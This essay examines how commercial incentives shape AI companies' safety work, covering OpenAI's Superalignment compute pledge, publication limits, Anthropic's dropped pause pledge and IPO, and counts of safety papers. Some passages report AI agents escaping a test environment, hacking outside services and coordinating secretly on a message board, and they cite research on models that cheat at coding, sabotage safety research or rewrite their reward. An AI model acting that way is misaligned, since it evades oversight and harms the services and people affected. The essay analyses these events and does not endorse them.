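A leader who understands a hidden problem still has to take people and chips from other work to address it. AI companies mostly make these choices in private, through quarterly budgets and reviews of draft papers, so outsiders learn about them from announcements, departing staff and leaks. A published pledge shows what a company promised, but often only insiders know whether the company kept it, and they may have grievances or shares to protect.

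### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead the team, and the company would give it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team is a good test of the argument about incentives because OpenAI had declared a long-term problem enormously important and specified how much computing power it would commit to solving it.

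OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to the promised 20% of computing power. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

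Kahn doesn't name these people, who feared losing their jobs or shares. Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OODA Loop summarises a separate account from an unnamed team member, who also said requests were refused. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of computing power was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

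It is harder to say whether OpenAI had broken its pledge by the time the team ended. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and suggested three possible methods.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due each year | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | About 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | About 4 |
| Very little at first, most of it in the fourth year | 1, 1, 1, then 17 | About 1 |

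If the New Yorker's figure refers to the same chips, it is too low for the first two readings of the promise but could fit the third. OpenAI also wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted those teams' computing as well. Because the promise was so loose, the team had little to cite when an executive turned down a request.

Product pressure is one explanation for the refusals, and Leike's words support it, but company politics is another. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman came back. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of them thought the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, but one said it had been there from the start, which fits the commercial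 explanation better. We also don't know how often OpenAI refused other teams. If chips were scarce for everybody, the refusals are weaker evidence of how the company prioritized safety.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also disagreed with Leike about method. They replied to him that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. By Kahn's summary, their approach put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That is a respectable view and resembles the best reply to the streetlight argument, but such testing is also the kind of safety work a company needs before it can release its next product.

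Some of the expertise moved to competitors. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left OpenAI in the months around the team's end, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike joined Anthropic, and Schulman also worked there for a few months, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025). Research on controlling very capable AI therefore lost less than OpenAI did, though people who change employers leave unfinished projects behind.

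### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. It dissolved a team that advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI about as capable as a person in all areas). In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Despite its name, the team promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so its end is weak evidence about technical research on alignment.

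The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW that it had not, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects, so the disagreement is partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

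Splitting up such a team could make OpenAI safer. Warnings sent to a central group can be filed without anyone acting on them, whereas a specialist who sits with the engineers may catch a fault while they can still change the design. But that specialist works next to people who want to ship the product. There may also be no one clearly responsible for a risk that crosses subjects, such as a model that is good at both hacking and deceiving its monitors.

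The departures of OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics in 2026 don't show that the company treated their work worse than the rest, because many people also left the commercial side. According to Fortune (2026), the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July, and the Financial Times reported in August that the head of ethics had gone too. Fortune also lists the heads of applications, enterprise sales and the video app Sora among those who left that year.

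A yearly record of how many people and how much computing time OpenAI gives to long-horizon safety would settle the matter, but the company doesn't publish one. When the New Yorker asked to talk to its researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have known the term, but the answer is still odd, since OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the subject less than three years before.

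Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's former head of Preparedness, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. By OpenAI's own account of the future, this was one of the most important long-horizon problems, though forecasts now put it too close to be called long-horizon. So the company hasn't abandoned such problems altogether, and the nearer forecasts may have done more to advance work on this one than the old pledge did.

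### Permission to publish

Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. The researchers said that papers now needed approval from more people, and that the company could hold papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. One employee said that DeepMind had stopped a paper that made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its rivals. The company replied that it remained committed to publishing and that its teams could still do so under the new policies.

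In December 2025 WIRED reported, again citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company that September, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was caught between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate. After he left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it was putting AI into the world, should also build solutions. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research under a chief economist.

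A company has an obvious reason to hold back a method that improves its models, since rivals could copy it for free. It has a different reason to hold back a paper showing that its chatbot gives unsafe answers. Publishing would do some harm to its reputation, while most of the benefit would go to customers, who could then choose another product. The work blocked in the two disputes was not mainly about distant problems, but blocking it affects long-horizon safety indirectly. Outsiders find it harder to see how current models fail, and policymakers have less evidence when they ask what later models might do.

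Tighter publication review could push researchers towards safety work. Someone who wants to publish but can't get permission to describe a new training method may instead study interpretability or deception in AI models, where a paper reveals less to competitors. Anthropic publishes a great deal on both. If researchers often switch topics for this reason, a company's published work will look more focused on safety than its research as a whole is.

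Until 2024 OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. Its separation agreements allowed it to take back shares from anyone who criticised the company or even acknowledged the restriction, according to Kahn. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The old terms help explain why so many of the people who described the Superalignment team wouldn't give their names. They also suggest that a lack of public complaints before then was poor evidence that staff were satisfied.

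### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer includes that promise. Anthropic now publishes safety plans and regular reports on risk, and would delay development only in narrower circumstances. It would not expect to stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

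One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anybody for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced on. Anthropic also said that the levels had been harder to apply than it expected, because tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had reached one. It added that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company couldn't provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against theft by a hostile state.

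The first reason follows the same logic as Gan's model, in which companies race because a delay hurts a company far more if its rivals don't delay too. That reason may well be correct, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023 and made the promise anyway, partly hoping that other companies would copy it and governments would turn it into law. When that didn't happen on the scale Anthropic wanted, the promise became harder to keep and less likely to change what anyone else did.

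Critics offer a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic had more money at stake. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the binding commitment was in place when the company was worth $4 billion, remained until it was worth $183 billion, and was gone at $380 billion. This proves little by itself, because the company's value rose at almost every funding round, so nearly any decision it made in 2026 would coincide with a record valuation. The two explanations are hard to separate because strong competitors and a lot of money at stake both make pausing alone more expensive.

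Also in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the dispute was still in the courts in October and that Anthropic had warned investors it could lose customers over it. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic doesn't give up every principle that costs it money.

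Refusing a customer differs from pausing, though. Anthropic lost some sales but could keep training its next model, and many of its staff and other customers admired the refusal. A pause would have put the whole business at risk for as long as it lasted. The harms at issue with the Pentagon were also immediate and easy to picture, whereas a pledge to pause is most useful against dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, when a company has the least outside support for stopping.

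### Interpretability, model welfare and philosophers

Anthropic has paid for work that a firm interested only in next year's sales would probably have skipped. It has had a large interpretability group since its early days, when it was unclear how the research would benefit customers. The research has since become more useful. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs that it recognised when it was being tested. When they suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Such work helps a company recruit researchers and judge how far it can trust its own safety tests. It also requires highly paid staff and chips that could have served customers or trained a bigger model.

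Model welfare is the question of whether AI systems can be harmed and, if so, how to treat them. It is a philosophical problem with no obvious buyer. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on it in 2024 and announced a research programme the following year. It then let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released for as long as the company existed.

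These measures cost Anthropic little, since storing old weights is inexpensive for a company of its size and few users will ever have a chatbot end a conversation with them. They also make Anthropic look thoughtful to the sort of people it recruits, and give it some practice with a question that could become urgent. Its concern may still be sincere, but a harder test would come if researchers found evidence that long coding jobs distressed a model. If preventing that distress cost 10% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion every three months at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026.

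Companies also employ philosophers. Amanda Askell leads work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, and Iason Gabriel works on ethics at Google DeepMind. They are better placed to influence what AI systems do than almost any philosophy professor. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and discusses at length honesty, moral uncertainty and whether Claude has interests of its own. In it, Anthropic concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

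A chatbot's character is part of the product, which gives a company a reason to pay for some kinds of philosophy. People ask Claude whether to put a parent in a nursing home, for example, and they may go elsewhere if the answer is preachy or callous. This gives Anthropic an incentive to produce advice that sensible users find helpful and fair, but much less incentive to answer underlying questions, such as how to act under moral uncertainty. Its guidelines can tell Claude to be modest and weigh several moral theories, and the company can then release the model without resolving those questions.

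These cases count against a strong version of the argument, in which companies ignore everything distant or philosophical. They fit a weaker version fairly well, in which companies support such work while it costs little or helps the product a little. The founders' convictions probably explain much of the rest. Nobody outside the companies has yet seen how one responds when acting on the philosophers' conclusions would cost it a lot of money.

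### What the 2026 breaches changed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had already been working together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive said that keeping close watch on what agents do is the "101 of agent monitoring".

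OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, the first time it had done so for safety reasons. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, though work on products had continued. The company isolated its test environments better and set AI models to watch other models in training. If something looks wrong, the system now alerts staff within 30 minutes. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run.

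OpenAI said the new safeguards would add an average of 20% to the computing that some parts of training need. The Superalignment pledge was also for 20%, but of all the computing the company had secured. OpenAI gave its researchers much less computing than they understood it had promised for preventing a loss of control some years away. It accepted a large, continuing increase in computing once agents had actually escaped.

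OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack. The company also acted because it had found that an unreleased model, Astra, reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, which committed it to pausing development at that point. This written commitment seems to have worked, at least for a few weeks. Unlike the pledge of computing power, it had a threshold that staff could test for. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

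These decisions suggest that leaders sometimes hold back an AI because of problems they can see, as Wei Dai's argument assumes. They also had commercial reasons. An agent that goes beyond what its user authorised is both dangerous and a bad product, and few businesses would buy an agent that might attack one of their suppliers.

After the breaches, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which took them away from building things to sell. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, so these engineers were a little under 3% of the staff. All three areas concern systems that customers already use, and the company itself gets much of the benefit of the work.

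Some of this work may have reached long-horizon problems. Part of OpenAI's response was to monitor a model's chain of thought more closely, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, to find out what the model's goals are. Staff will need to know that about much more capable systems too. But the text doesn't always accurately explain why a model does something, and training can teach a model to hide its reasons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make this less likely. If researchers learn how to keep the chain of thought accurate, their methods could still be useful for later models.

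None of the announced responses dealt with how an AI should handle moral uncertainty or how to tell whether it is slowly changing its users' values, which is unsurprising because a hack doesn't raise those questions. The engineers Anthropic moved came from product work, not from research on distant problems, so the breaches didn't necessarily set that research back. But if companies always respond to the latest incident, they may put off indefinitely the problems that never cause one.

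### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI is also preparing for a flotation. TNW reports that Altman has told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business, and that OpenAI has closed Sora. A manager who wants the accounts to show low costs could easily see a long-term safety project as a side quest.

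Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote for faster development. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes a trust that elects most of the directors and whose members have no financial stake. The company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The board also has a safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

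This protects the founders' judgement more than it protects safety. Outside investors can't easily stop the founders from spending billions on a problem that won't make money, but nor can outsiders easily get them to work on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders must trust the founders to do right by humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them, and that the trust looks like a competent governance body but isn't an AI safety body.

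Financial commitments can put pressure on a company even without shareholder votes. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would not quite cover the payments due in the next 12 months, even before salaries. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could survive a bad year, but the commitments make sense only if sales grow enormously.

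We can roughly estimate what delaying a model might cost Anthropic. Its revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. If a delay meant missing another quarter of growth at that rate, the company would lose about $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter alone. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic hasn't been public long enough for anyone to know.

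Staff also have more at stake. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most will have to wait months to sell the rest, and a fall in the share price before then would cost them money. Once they have sold, some will be rich enough to resign over a safety dispute without worrying about money, which Kahn's frightened sources at OpenAI could not do.

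Anthropic's IPO filing also contains more than 90 pages of risk factors, an unusually detailed account of the dangers the company thinks could hurt its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote so much about risks to investors and so little about risks to everyone else. The law mostly requires that focus in such a filing. Still, some harms to the public could also hurt the company financially. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious accident with any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to help make its rivals' AI safer.

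On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe. He said it would not bend to business or political pressure, and would direct its talent even more towards safety. A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let independent evaluators in even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to promise as little as possible there. Neither the filing nor Amodei's promise firmly establishes what Anthropic would do alone if a rival were about to overtake it.

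Amodei also compared the company to a driver who used to drive at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200 because AI helps to build AI, and chooses 90 for safety. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that he said Anthropic would use the surplus for "building the model in the right way". If that is accurate, it is a very large commitment to safety, though Anthropic would still be moving 50% faster than before.

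The share of the surplus that goes to long-horizon problems may depend less and less on the number of researchers. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. If AI does most of the research, a manager can assign a thousand agents to a neglected question in an afternoon without having to persuade a biologist or a physicist to change topic. But those agents run on chips that paying customers also want, so each such project will have to secure computing power, which the Superalignment team repeatedly failed to do.

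## What counts of published papers show

Companies keep their safety budgets mostly secret, but anyone can count the papers they publish. Since 2024, several research groups have sorted large numbers of AI papers by topic. The dominant topics are those that researchers can study on a model in a laboratory and score automatically. Some present harms get plenty of attention and others get almost none, so a preference for immediate problems over distant ones can't alone explain what gets studied.

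### What three companies published up to 2024

Delaney and colleagues looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked for one of the three. The researchers read the companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for safety terms in titles. They then assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the single category that fitted it best.

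| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
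| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| AI control | 0 | 0% |

The top-ranked topic also did the most to make chatbots worth paying for, which fits the argument about incentives. Interpretability fits the argument less well. Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers on it, so its high rank partly reflects one company's interests.

The numbers at the bottom of the table are sensitive to how papers were selected and categorized. Google DeepMind had a whole team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers had helped to build Melting Pot, a set of scenarios that test whether AI agents cooperate. The papers on Melting Pot didn't qualify, for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title without the right search terms. The zero for multi-agent safety therefore doesn't show that the companies did no work on it. Assigning each paper to a single category also affects the counts.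 In one experiment from 2024, a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, which could count as research on power-seeking or on model organisms. Moving one such paper into the model organisms category would double that category's count.

### How the 2024 predictions turned out

Delaney and colleagues predicted from their analysis of incentives that companies would continue to have little reason to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. They expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

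The prediction about model organisms has proved the least accurate. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. In June 2025 OpenAI published research on models that became broadly malicious after training on bad advice about a single subject. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model it had allowed to learn to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, without being trained to.

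Delaney and colleagues had allowed for some of this, saying that Anthropic might continue such research against its incentives, so OpenAI's work is better evidence that their prediction was wrong. One likely reason is that model organisms became more useful. In 2024 they seemed too simple to teach a company much about improving its products. But the cheating model learned its behavior in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its commercial models, and a company that sells coding agents needs to know whether a little cheating leads to sabotage.

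Conference papers alone, by contrast, would suggest that Delaney and colleagues were right. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about safety, and only three of those had model organisms as their main topic. However, companies often release such work on their own websites or as preprints, which Silva did not count.

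The prediction about multi-agent safety has held up better. Silva found just 19 conference papers on the subject in six years, from companies and universities together. Google DeepMind's researchers did publish papers in 2025 on markets in which AI agents trade with each other, and on the dangers of large groups of individually harmless agents. OpenAI's discovery in 2026 that its agents had been coordinating on a message board gives companies a much stronger reason to study the subject, but any resulting papers will be too recent for these counts.

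Safety by design also seems to have stayed rare at the leading companies. Some of the best-known work is happening elsewhere, in projects funded by the British government's ARIA programme and at LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Silva's nearest category, with 37 papers, is agent foundations, which Delaney and colleagues treat as one kind of safety by design. Silva doesn't separate company papers from university papers, so the count is only indirect evidence about companies.

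Companies adopted AI control, as predicted. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 includes monitoring and access limits meant to contain a model even if it is misaligned, and OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor other models during training. Yet Silva found only two conference papers on control. Apparently, a safety method can become part of how companies work while rarely appearing in conference papers.

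These examples can refute a claim that companies will avoid a topic, but they can't show what share of company research the topic now receives. Measuring that share would require repeating the 2024 count with the same rules.

### Why agent foundations' share fell

In Silva's data, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight, so the drop doesn't show that researchers abandoned the subject. Its share fell because the conferences accepted far more safety papers overall, 1,282 in 2025 compared with 34 in 2020.

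| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations papers (calculated) | 6 | 8 |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations as a share of all papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |

Six and eight are the only paper counts that give the published percentages after rounding. Silva has not yet released the list of papers, but the counts can be checked against the six-year total of 37. If 14 papers appeared in the first and last years, 23 appeared in the four years between, or just under six a year. Output was therefore roughly flat, and the share fell because other safety research grew greatly.

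Interpretability and related work on understanding models grew from 19 papers to about 417, even though their share of safety papers fell from 56% to 33%.

Agent foundations did fall behind, though, as almost no newcomers chose to work on it. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the subject would have needed about 17 papers in 2025 to keep pace with machine learning as a whole. To keep its share of safety research, it would have needed about 226.

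This fits John Wentworth's story, in which people who start on hard problems get stuck and leave, but other explanations fit equally well. Chatbots became widely available after 2022 and gave thousands of researchers something new to experiment on, so other safety research could have grown without anyone leaving agent foundations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, has also moved away from it. Delaney and colleagues note that the institute's stated reason was pessimism about getting significant results in the time available. That reason depends on how soon very capable AI will arrive and has little to do with profits or publications.

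We also shouldn't put much weight on six papers. One more or fewer in 2020 would have changed the share by three percentage points, and Silva warns that shares based on fewer than 50 papers are unstable. The model sorted papers by title and abstract alone. When a second model sorted a sample of them, it put 85% in the same broad group as the first had, so a few papers could easily be in the wrong group.

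### Harms from products in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked how much research examines AI products after their release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit, so if two of its four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper.

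By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety, compared with 12% of the universities', but the universities published more safety papers in total.

Company safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias and ethics came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, including those not about safety, for words linked to risky uses and effects of AI. They found such words in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

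| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share that are safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

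The 4% and 6% are rough figures. A paper on forecasting share prices counts towards finance if its abstract contains the word "financial", and most of the finance papers were not safety research. But a paper about patients doesn't count towards medicine unless it also uses a word such as "hospital" or "clinician". The percentages are also shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers alone. Multiplying out the rows of the table gives very roughly 110 safety papers on these subjects, or about 16% of the safety papers in the sample, which suggests much less neglect.

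The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but the companies published nearly as many on factual and coding errors, so a company paper was about twice as likely as a university paper to deal with them. It was only about a third as likely to deal with misinformation. Both problems exist now, but factual errors hurt paying customers, while misinformation mostly hurts other people.

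This pattern fits the argument about captured share, but it is hard to explain if companies simply prefer near problems to far ones. The numbers are small, though, and universities have other reasons to study some of these subjects, since many have medical schools, for example. Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives, along with the influence of ideas about existential risk.

Some gaps are clear despite the crude method. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on users becoming addicted to AI or forming relationships with it, and only four on moderation and filtering, which companies rely on to block harmful content.

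In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences for research on addiction and on deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill because AI does the work. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 dealt with AI's effects on people's thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. They also searched the technical documents that companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek published about their models between 2022 and 2025. These often covered hate speech, weapons and factual accuracy, but very rarely deskilling or addiction.

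The conferences did publish a great deal about other present harms, and false information and discrimination were the two biggest safety topics in the search. These harms appear in a single answer, where a rater or another model can spot them. To find out whether programmers who use AI are forgetting how to debug, a researcher would have to follow them for months and compare them with programmers who work without it. Solving this problem would also go against a company's interests, since users who rely less on a chatbot bring in less money.

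A keyword search for deskilling will miss papers that use other words for it, such as "overreliance". The conferences are also an odd place to look. Research on people's skills more often appears in medical, psychological and education journals, and Chalkidis and Søgaard describe several examples:

- Doctors who had grown used to AI assistance with colonoscopies became worse at doing them unaided.
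- In a trial with nearly 1,000 consultants, those who had AI did better at data-science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved.
- In a study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging.

AI companies have not ignored these harms completely, since they took part in some of this research. Anthropic published the study of programmers, and OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. The people who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though lonely people may simply use it more.

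It is harder to say whether the harms are neglected in the full sense, because nobody knows how serious they are. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from surveys at a single point in time or from unusual groups of users. Still, a harm that might affect hundreds of millions of people seems to deserve study in more than 10 of 18,000 papers.

Silva's data suggest that much of safety research has little contact with people. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated scores. Only 1% studied human participants, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited a system. About one in nine abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, even in passing.

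Silva, who was mainly interested in racial harm, found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most research on social bias under ethics instead of safety. But one category of safety papers explicitly included tests for biased and unfair outputs, and none of its 91 papers dealt with race in any depth. Researchers have found that filters meant to remove toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. Papers about this harm describe it as a matter of ethics, even though a safety measure causes it.

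Papers on catastrophic risks were also rare. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risks together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total. That figure is probably too low because each paper was counted under only one main topic. A paper on detecting lies from a model's internal computations, for example, would probably count as interpretability. Still, the same conferences publish strikingly little about either addiction or catastrophe, and researchers can't easily measure either by running a benchmark overnight. This suggests that ease of measurement affects what gets published at least as much as how soon the harm will come.

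### Why the totals differ

The counts disagree about how much safety research there is, mainly because the researchers looked in different places and meant different things by "safety".

| Count | Where the researchers looked | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | Not calculated |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439 | 16% at companies, 12% at universities |
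| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading machine-learning and language conferences, 2025 | Over 2,000 of about 18,000 | About 12% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | 1,282 of 20,160 | 6.4% |

Delaney and colleagues have the smallest total because they included only technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, which would normally exclude a paper on hate speech. Strauss and colleagues' total is higher, at 383 company papers, because they covered two more companies and a longer period, and included subjects such as privacy, policy and harm from products in use. They also counted a paper if any of its authors worked at a company, whereas Delaney and colleagues generally looked only at the first author.

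The last two rows cover the same year and many of the same conferences, yet one share is nearly double the other. Chalkidis and Søgaard count research on discrimination, toxic language and factual errors as safety. Silva puts discrimination under ethics and much of the work on reliability in a separate category. Adding Silva's ethics papers to the safety papers at the machine-learning and language conferences gives 2,091, close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's total. The match is partly luck, since Silva's ethics papers include a lot of work on privacy and the two lists of conferences aren't identical. But it shows that the count depends heavily on where researchers draw the line between safety and ethics.

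Silva also compared the results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. Of the 1,882 papers they had called safety research, Silva's method classed only 27% as safety. It classed another 31% as work on reliability, 32% as ordinary machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. The two classifications agreed much more about ethics papers, where the corresponding figure was 81%. Different reasonable definitions can therefore support the claim that safety research is booming or the claim that it hardly exists.

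None of these definitions is simply wrong. Silva chose a narrow one because it resembles the definition in AI companies' own safety policies, and Strauss and colleagues chose a broad one because they wanted to know what happens after release. But it would be a mistake to compare numbers from different counts and conclude, for example, that safety's share of research halved between March and December 2025.

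### What counting papers leaves out

Companies hold back more of their research on some subjects than on others. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness gets more attention than its 10 papers indicate, because companies may withhold work on resisting attacks that could help attackers. Some research also goes unpublished because nobody wants to spend a month writing it up.

Secrecy can distort the comparison between companies and universities too. Suppose a company and a university each produce 100 papers, 12 of them on safety. The university publishes all of its papers. The company publishes its 12 safety papers but keeps 25 of the others secret to protect its products. Safety is then 12 of the company's 75 published papers, or 16%, compared with 12% at the university. Those are the percentages that Strauss and colleagues found, so their result doesn't show that companies put more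 of their effort into safety. (If companies also suppress embarrassing safety findings, the bias could run the other way.)

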